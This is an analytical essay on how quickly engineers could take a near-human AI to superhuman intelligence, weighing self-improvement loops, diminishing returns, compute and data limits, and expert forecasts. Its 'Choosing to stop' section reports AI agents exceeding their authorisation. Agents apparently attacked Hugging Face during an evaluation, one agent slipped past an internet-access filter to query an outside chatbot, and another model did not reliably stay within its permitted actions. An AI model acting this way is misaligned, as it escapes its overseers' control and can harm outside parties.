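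OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 81-page document about the models doesn't mention this.

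These reports describe a great deal of help. None describes an AI that chose the direction of its successor's development and carried it through.

### When each improvement pays for the next

Help from AI could still change the nature of the process. If a better model speeds up research enough to produce another improvement of the same size, progress can accelerate without more people or more computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and derive a condition for it:

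r × s × k > 1

- r is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability.
- s is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a model one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
- k is the number of points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

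They take r to be 1, on the rough assumption that efficiency and effort both triple every year. They estimate from past models that k is 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The condition then requires s to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the switch had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

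Nobody has measured s properly. As a rough guide, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If engineers have since become four times as productive, their productivity has grown about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. For growth to average 15% per point, they would have to be more than nine times as productive.

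At 9%, a one-point improvement leads to a further 0.56 of a point, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The loop would more than double the effect of what people put in, then fade. The true figure for the period may well be lower than 9%, since four times is probably an exaggeration and programming is only part of research. But the figure is an average, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did.

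The calculation is also sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before and efficiency isn't, r has fallen and the threshold has risen. The paper's conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but a small amount of new data could overturn it.

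Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce a generally superhuman system. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities a model needs to improve algorithms, which are enough to keep the loop going, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. An AI might become extraordinarily good at mathematics, programming and making training cheaper, while its legal judgement improved slowly for lack of training data.

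An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI finds ways to reduce the compute for only one of them. Once that process needs almost no compute, the total has fallen by about half, and it can't fall much further until someone improves the other process.

### How much of this was ordinary engineering

People made nearly all of the progress up to early 2025. Researchers were already using AI tools, but a study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that the tools slowed them down. Much of the work behind GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, therefore probably owed little to help from earlier models. If so, human designers more than doubled the score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, from 27 to 57, largely on their own. That strongly supports the claim that people can improve a general system a long way without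 waiting for it to redesign itself.

The period since then produced the most striking results but is harder to classify. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% while AI was taking over most of the coding. People still set the goals, allocated the computers and decided what to release, so "ordinary engineering" remains the better description, though it now includes many cases in which an assistant devises a method the engineer hadn't thought of.

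Kirgis and colleagues incidentally ran a small test of whether an AI could do this engineering. After their pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the agents' logs and asked it to improve the software and instructions that the agents worked with. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and replaced one rule with another, but this didn't seem to fix the underlying problems, and the researchers had to keep refining the setup themselves. An agent with a clear score to raise would probably have done better, since other researchers have had agents improve coding tools and training programs using scores that people supplied.

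Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced. That would be far more informative than the share of code that AI wrote. For a single model such as Astra, a company could list the changes that made the most difference and say who proposed each one, who designed the experiment and who decided to keep the change.

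## What could stop the improvement: diminishing returns, complexity, data, compute and choice

The computers and research behind recent progress cost more every year. Whether human engineers can do the remaining work (premise 5) therefore depends on how quickly that work gets harder and how long they can keep increasing their effort. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the two with a simple relation:

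rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort / recalcitrance

Design effort, which Bostrom called optimization power, depends on both the amount and the quality of the work. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The relation between these two quantities and the rate of improvement is true by the definition of recalcitrance, but it shows what someone would have to measure.

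Suppose again that the prototype scores 90 on a scale where a competent adult scores 100, and that the engineers want to reach 150. They put in 10 units of effort a year. If every point takes 2 units, they gain five points a year and finish in 12 years. The table shows what happens if the effort needed per point instead doubles at each ten-point stage.

| Stage | Effort per point | Effort for the stage | Years at 10 units a year | Yearly effort to finish the stage in two years |
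|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 to 110 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| 110 to 120 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 40 |
| 120 to 130 | 16 | 160 | 16 | 80 |
| 130 to 140 | 32 | 320 | 32 | 160 |
| 140 to 150 | 64 | 640 | 64 | 320 |

A team that never grows needs 126 years, while one that doubles its annual effort every two years needs 12. By the end, the growing team is putting in 32 times as much effort a year as when it started. Even if each improvement takes more effort than the last, that doesn't have to stop the engineers if they can keep increasing their effort.

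Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low around human level. For example, a machine that had just reached that level could quickly read a whole library or move to more hardware. Commenters in an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, objected that its builders would already have used such easy gains to reach human level. The history of language models supports their objection, because developers trained the models on a large part of the internet, using enormous computers, when the models were still worse than people at most work.

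### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that recalcitrance rises comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. In its most striking case, Moore's law, keeping up the doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in the chip industry's research productivity at about 6.8% a year, so effort must double roughly every ten years to maintain the pace.

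In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) adds examples from medicine and farming. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He expects AI systems that do research to face the same problem, because replacing the researchers doesn't make the remaining discoveries easier.

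The chip industry kept doubling chip density for four decades, which is encouraging for engineers who can afford to expand their research effort. Between 1971 and 2014 density doubled about 21 times, while the effort behind each doubling doubled about four times, or roughly once for every five doublings of density. AI software may improve less for each doubling of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so efficiency doubles once for each doubling of effort. Their figures are rough, but if they are about right, AI developers have to expand their effort much faster than chip makers did to get the same proportional gain.

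### How far the economics counts against the engineers

Thorstad mainly argues against the intelligence explosion. Bostrom supposed that an AI system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, so that recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) halves whenever intelligence doubles. If the machine then adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, growth accelerates until, mathematically, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad replied that the effort behind better hardware had grown eighteenfold, and that intelligence hadn't grown at the same rate as hardware.

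His second point matters far more than the first. Twenty-one doublings make a chip about two million times as dense. If intelligence had grown in proportion, the effort per unit of intelligence would have fallen more than 100,000-fold, even with 18 times as many researchers, and some version of Bostrom's explosion would still follow. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly calls it odd that Bloom and colleagues treat constant doubling as the normal case, since doubling the density of a modern chip adds millions of times as many transistors as it did in the early 1970s.

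Performance has risen much more slowly than transistor counts, however. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in each field. By that measure, each further gain of the same size takes more computing power than the last.

Diminishing returns are a serious objection to an intelligence explosion but a weaker one to the claim that engineers could improve a prototype into superhuman intelligence. Chess programs gained rating points steadily right through the human range as programmers got faster computers to run them on. Thorstad, who argues against growth over many orders of magnitude, accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Building a system well beyond the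 best humans might take only a few good advances, though nobody knows how large they would have to be.

Defenders of an intelligence explosion mostly answer that AI will supply the extra effort. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had already treated the return on reinvesting AI's work in better AI as the key issue. In the model behind Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, better software makes AI better at research quickly enough to outpace diminishing returns. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote with a co-author, also defends a weaker version of the hypothesis that would still matter for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could plausibly and quickly change what models can do in ways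 that matter for safety.

Researchers disagree about how much AI would add to research effort. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, its co-author imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher. A laboratory that grows by hiring has to settle for weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava would be as good as she is. A critic agreed that a few copies would help, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

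If the conclusion depends on these replies, premise 5 is doubtful. If returns diminish so steeply that only a million AI researchers setting their own agenda could supply the effort, superhuman intelligence might still arrive, but human engineers would not have produced it. The claim that engineers could produce it still holds if people continue to choose the projects and judge the results while AI does most of the work in between.

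### The complexity brake

Money and effort might not help if the problem becomes too complicated to understand. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They used the term "complexity brake" to describe how scientists need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories as they study a natural system more deeply. They thought better AI software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and expected the brake to slow progress towards that understanding however fast computers became.

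Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen feared, because the instructions for growing one fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concern the brain. That is smaller than many computer programs. The brain looks far more complex because growth repeats the same patterns a huge number of times and learning supplies the rest.

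A short recipe can still be hard to find, and it may explain little about what it produces. The rules of the Game of Life fit into two sentences, but nobody could predict the glider just by reading them. But Kurzweil was right that engineers might need only a short recipe. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model, and developers wrote it without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought they would need. So the complexity brake has slowed understanding of the models (premise 1) much more than it has slowed their improvement.

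Complexity could still slow progress later. As developers add training stages, data sources and kinds of reward, a change that helps one ability becomes more likely to damage another. They then have to test each change more thoroughly than the last, which raises recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system further) even if good ideas are plentiful.

### Minds and their surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body and environment. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor. He also argued that people owe most of their problem-solving ability to civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, and much less to the individual brain. On this view, if someone improved the brain alone, its surroundings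 would soon limit what it could do.

He supported this with the history of science, where he argued that a huge growth in the number of researchers has produced roughly linear progress. This is close to Thorstad's argument, and the same answer applies, which is that linear progress can carry a system past the best humans if it lasts.

The point about surroundings is harder to dismiss, but a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn algebra, so the brain must also contribute a great deal. Engineers can improve the surroundings too. They give models search engines, programming tools and practice problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. Still, Chollet's argument suggests that improving only the network will achieve less than hoped. A model meant to outperform surgeons would need something like an operating theatre to learn in, and that is much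 more expensive than a computer game.

### Seven supposed bottlenecks

The futurist Anders Sandberg once posted a list of things that might limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) answers the list and adds an objection about quantum computing. Loosemore had warned in 2007 that designers might never find the right mechanisms, but the essay assumes that someone has built an AGI that can compete with the best human minds and understand its own design.

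| Supposed bottleneck | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pour money into any prototype that came close. |
| Slow experiments | More intelligence would probably find faster ways to get the same information. |
| Software complexity | The AGI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
| Hardware | If the first AGI needs a supercomputer, copying it will be slow at first but will get cheaper. |
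| Bandwidth | Much of the research divides into separate tasks, and signals in the brain are so slow that a machine has plenty of room for improvement. |
| The speed of light | Electronics could run a brain-like design a thousand times faster before this mattered. |
| Quantum computing | The brain shows no sign of needing it, and if it did, the delay would last only until suitable computers existed. |

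Loosemore and Goertzel were right about investment, which was scarce when they wrote and is now enormous. Several of their other replies rely on speed, but a mind that is faster and no better may still be unable to find some ideas. This is less of a problem for Loosemore and Goertzel, who start with a mind as good as the best humans, than for engineers whose prototype is worse than a competent adult.

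Loosemore and Goertzel's reply about experiments is cleverer. Laboratories are short of good scientists, they argued, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the limit on how fast anyone can do experiments. But a sensible laboratory spends its money wherever the next dollar helps most. If it lacked only scientists, it would buy less equipment and hire more scientists until shortages of both held it back about equally. A sudden supply of free scientists would then leave it short of equipment. Experiments may be nowhere near a physical limit, but extra intelligence would help less than Loosemore and Goertzel expected until somebody built more laboratories.

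In AI research, the equipment is mostly computers. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine for thinking and programming and one for the training run. Even if AI reduced the nine weeks to nothing, the project would go only ten times as fast. If the training run took five of the ten weeks, it would go only twice as fast. Forethought likewise names limited computing power and long training runs as the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, though it thinks developers could plausibly find ways around them.

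Nobody has a reliable figure for how much researchers and computers each contribute to AI progress. The forum post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* includes a formula for their shares, but its author later added a note that the reasoning was off.

### Compute, power and text

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Its report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. Epoch AI expected electric power and chip supply to be the tightest limits.

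In September 2026 Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. At full power it would use 8.3 terawatt-hours a year. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and projected about 945 for 2030, which is an average of about 108 gigawatts. If the largest site's power doubled every year, it would exceed that worldwide average after seven years, reaching 121 gigawatts.

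Developers can postpone this by spreading a training run over several sites and by using more efficient chips. But chips are also getting harder to improve. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Growth in compute will probably slow well before it stops, but engineers who rely on that growth have a limited number of years to reach superhuman intelligence.

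Text may run out sooner. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion weights, using about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. The training run that Epoch considers feasible for 2030 would use seven times as many operations.

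The best reply to the worry about a shortage of text is that models can make their own training material, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. This works much less well where nobody can score the answers automatically. A shortage of text would therefore make the systems' abilities more uneven, with faster progress in mathematics than in history and law, where people have to judge the answers.

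Better algorithms would reduce the need for both compute and text, but estimates of how quickly they improve vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, that range would make training between about 20 and 4,096 times as efficient, which is too wide a spread to tell an engineer whether better algorithms would compensate for a shortage of chips.

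Gains in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their tests on small models, together with published estimates for other innovations, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over earlier networks grows with the size of the training run. If training runs stop growing, some of the efficiency gains will stop too.

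### Judging work the designers could not do

Engineers also have to know whether a change has helped, and that gets harder as the system becomes more capable than they are. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released, TNW reported. Many came with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 14 years to read them all.

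Outside mathematics, engineers can wait to see what happens, as the farmers did, but they need many cases to tell whether a system has improved. Suppose the old version makes good business decisions 60% of the time and the new version 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the engineers would need nearly 1,500 decisions from each version. If each decision takes five years to judge, they will have replaced both versions long before they learn which was better.

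Researchers have looked for ways to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This is promising, but the judges could have answered the questions easily if they had read the story. It would be much harder for them to judge an argument they couldn't follow even with all the evidence.

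A strong model may also be able to learn from a weak teacher without copying its mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With a method that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was better than its teacher but worse than it could have done with correct answers. Engineers with only weak judges may therefore be able to keep improving a system but leave a good part of its ability unused.

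### Choosing to stop

Engineers who could keep improving the prototype may decide not to. Chalmers counts this among his defeaters, and a decision to stop doesn't show that they were unable to continue. In 2026, two of the leading companies stopped parts of their work.

In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

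A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

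A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI chose not to release it, but partly because its engineers hadn't solved this problem. If more capable systems are also harder to control, recalcitrance should include the effort of controlling them as well as the effort of making them more intelligent.

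Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Semafor had reported in February that, under a new safety policy, the company would no longer stop development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so a long halt would probably require an agreement among the companies or a government order.

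In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the end of the month Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

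## Estimates of the time from human level to superhuman

Scarce data, rising costs and decisions to pause could all lengthen the step from a near-human system to a superhuman one. Researchers have tried to estimate how many years the step would take by polling experts and building models. Most of their forecasts are about when human-level AI will arrive, so the length of the step often has to be calculated by subtracting one date from another.

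### Dates from 2007

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, sixteen years later. In 2008 he was still giving the 2029 date, as Boyers reported in *Artificial Intelligence at Human Level by 2029?*. But he defined the singularity by what all machines together could do, and expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. A single machine well beyond the best humans would presumably exist long before that, so sixteen years is closer to an upper limit on his estimate of the time from human level to superhuman.

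Goertzel allowed for a wide range of dates and objected that Kurzweil gave no error bars. In his 2007 talk, he said it was much easier to predict what will happen than when, and pointed out that Microsoft couldn't even predict how long its next version of Windows would take. He was more definite in 2024, when he said he expected both AGI and a superintelligent successor within three to eight years, which leaves little time between the two.

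In August 2007, Bruce Klein, who worked with Goertzel at Novamente, ran an informal online poll asking "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" About half of the 888 responses named a date before 2050, according to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*. The respondents were "friends" of some unspecified kind. A bigger problem is the word "surpass", because someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 and superhuman AI in 2060 could reasonably have given either date.

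### Twenty-one people at a conference

Two years later, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described a survey in which 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington estimated separately when AI would pass a Turing test, do the work of a third-grade pupil, do research worthy of a Nobel prize, and become superhuman. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

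Nobel-quality research is roughly the level of the best humans, so the gap between that milestone and the last one, superhuman intelligence, is close to the gap between human level and superhuman. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* (destinyland) reports that seven of the 21 respondents expected Nobel-quality work within 20 years, and that five of those seven expected superhuman intelligence to come with it. A blog post about the survey, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), notes that a significant percentage answered "never", particularly for superhuman intelligence. Estimates of the gap therefore ranged from almost no time to forever, so an average would not mean much.

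The respondents also had to imagine that the field received an extra $100 billion, though a typing error changed this to $1 billion for some of them. Their predictions moved by only a few years. If they were right, money was not the main obstacle, which counts against the idea that engineers can overcome rising difficulty by spending more. But they were guessing about a field that then had very little money, and the large budgets have since gone to methods that most of them weren't using.

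### Two years and thirty years

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 of 170 respondents in four groups, including people who had attended conferences on AGI and the most-cited researchers in AI. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that such a system would exist one day, and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of that point.

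AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The table gives the median answers.

| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers only | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

The first two rows roughly fit a constant yearly chance of success. A 5% yearly chance adds up to about 10% after two years and 79% after thirty, and reaches even odds after about 14 years. A 2.5% yearly chance adds up to about 5% after two years and 53% after thirty, and reaches even odds after about 27 years. The estimated time from human level to superhuman is therefore about twice as long for one group of respondents as for the other. Neither group is obviously the better guide, because people who go to AGI conferences are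 likely to think AGI is near, while famous researchers may owe their reputations to methods that AGI would make obsolete.

The wording also differed. AI Impacts asked about machines "vastly better" than people at all professions, and explained that this could mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A respondent could have said yes while expecting a competent machine lawyer to become a thousand times cheaper but no better at law, which wouldn't count as superhuman intelligence.

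### Fifty-six years from a change of wording

Surveys also define human level differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports estimates from 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is much harder than matching a typical human in most professions. A machine that could do it would already have surpassed most, and perhaps all, of the range of human ability.

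AI Impacts has repeated the question with larger samples, including 2,778 people for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It published the fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave these machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in the second, 2047 in the third and 2042 in the fourth.

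When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the dates for every task and every occupation should be almost the same, but they are 56 years apart. AI Impacts isn't sure why. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of translation and programming, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, priests and police officers. The change of wording moved the answers by far more than the roughly 14 years that Müller and Bostrom's respondents implied for the whole step to superintelligence, so subtracting a date in one survey from a date in another would be a mistaken way to estimate the length of that step.

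AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew on. Researchers at these companies see the newest models first and also have the most to gain from optimism about them.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists and 5.9% said superintelligence does, so most of those who think AI has reached human level think it is not yet superintelligent. More than half (52.4%) thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so they must doubt that today's method can reach human level, let alone exceed it.

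### Human researchers alone

None of these surveys asked how long the step would take if people did all the work. The AI 2027 project did estimate this. Its scenario has AI pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, as *Introducing AI 2027* summarises. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out the reasoning behind the second half of that story, using four milestones:

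- A superhuman coder does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 copies for every human researcher it employs, using 5% of its computers.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the company's best human researcher than that person is above the median one, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
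- Artificial superintelligence is as far beyond the best professional in every kind of intellectual work, with the median professional in the whole field as the reference point.

For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long a fixed number of human researchers would take without AI help or extra computers. They then estimated the speed-up from AI, meaning how many weeks of unassisted progress the researchers would make in one week with AI help.

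| Stage | Human researchers alone | Speed-up, from start to end | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

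Take the middle stage. At a speed-up of 25, nineteen years of work takes 19/25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. At 250 it takes four weeks. The true figure lies between these because the speed-up grows as the AI improves. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage for each equal amount of work completed, then:

T = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

- T is the calendar time.
- H is the number of years human researchers would need alone.
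- m₁ and m₂ are the speed-ups at the start and end of the stage.

With H = 19, m₁ = 25 and m₂ = 250, T is 0.30 years, which matches the median from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Their median forecast for the whole period from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year.

The column for human researchers alone is the most relevant to the claim that engineers could improve a near-human prototype into superhuman intelligence. In that column, the last two stages would take 114 years in total. On these estimates, people could do it, but not within the lifetime of anyone now at the company.

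The estimate of 114 years for the last two stages is too pessimistic about ordinary engineering. It holds computing power and the number of researchers constant, but companies keep adding both. Engineers can also use AI without giving up control. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that in the first stage elite human scientists will choose the experiments and teams of AI agents will carry them out, which would make progress five times as fast. If people kept that arrangement for the last two stages, the 114 years of work would take about 23. Whether the step takes one year or 23 therefore depends largely on whether AI takes over deciding what to try, at which point the process is no longer ordinary engineering.

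### Where the nineteen years came from

The formula for the middle stage assumes diminishing returns, with each doubling of all the research ever done improving the AI by a fixed factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the field would need about ten years of research at its 2025 pace to automate the median researcher at a leading company, and five more to automate the best one. Total research would grow from 10 to 15 over those five years, a factor of 1.5. They had defined the next stage as twice as large, so it requires a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 to 33.75, which takes another 18.75 years at that pace.

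If the step from median to best takes ten years instead of five, the same calculation gives 60 years. The result is very sensitive to a number that nobody has measured, so their 80% intervals are extremely wide, running from 2.3 to 380 years for the middle stage and from 2.4 to a million years for the last. An interval that wide makes the 95-year estimate nearly uninformative.

The speed-ups rest on similarly thin evidence. Multiplying the gains from each way superhuman researchers would help gave a speed-up of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland felt this was too high and preferred two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. One starts with researchers who think 30 times as fast but have no more computers, which they estimated would give a sevenfold speed-up. They multiplied this by 3 for having more researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then reduced the result because identical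 copies would share blind spots.

The opinions behind those numbers came from small groups, including six AI safety researchers, eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and five people at leading companies who were surveyed for another report. The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, since both methods use the same factor of 2.5. If all the speed-ups in the middle stage were a fifth as large, that stage would take about 18 months instead of under four.

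Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch thought the middle stage would take human researchers only 11.5 years without AI, and a year with it. They evidently expected AI to help much less. METR (2025) found a similar split in a study of forecasts. Experts thought progress would more likely than not become three times as fast if AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, were much more sceptical.

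The last speed-up, 2,000, also requires that AI can become far better at research than the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that better choice of experiments alone could eventually make research at least a thousand times as productive as the best people could. They argue that differences between researchers are large and show no sign of levelling off at the top. This is some evidence that AI could do better than the best human, but much weaker evidence that it could do a thousand times better. If even a perfect choice of experiments made research only ten times as productive, because the rest of the time was spent waiting for results, the later stages would take years.

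Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note in December 2025 saying that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That seems fair. The model is useful mainly for showing which guesses most affect the forecast.

### Later, then sooner

They also replaced the model that month with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because they assumed AI would help less with research before then, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese editor 一色 gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about three years apart. Allowing for factors the model left out, Lifland thought the gap would be two years and Kokotajlo thought it would be a year and a half.

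The forecast dates soon began to move earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved it slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had previously relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

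On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers were still in control. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic redacted parts of the report and that METR's team had some disagreements about it.

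Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their forecasts imply roughly even odds that AI would go from matching the best human researcher to matching the best human at nearly everything in less than a year.

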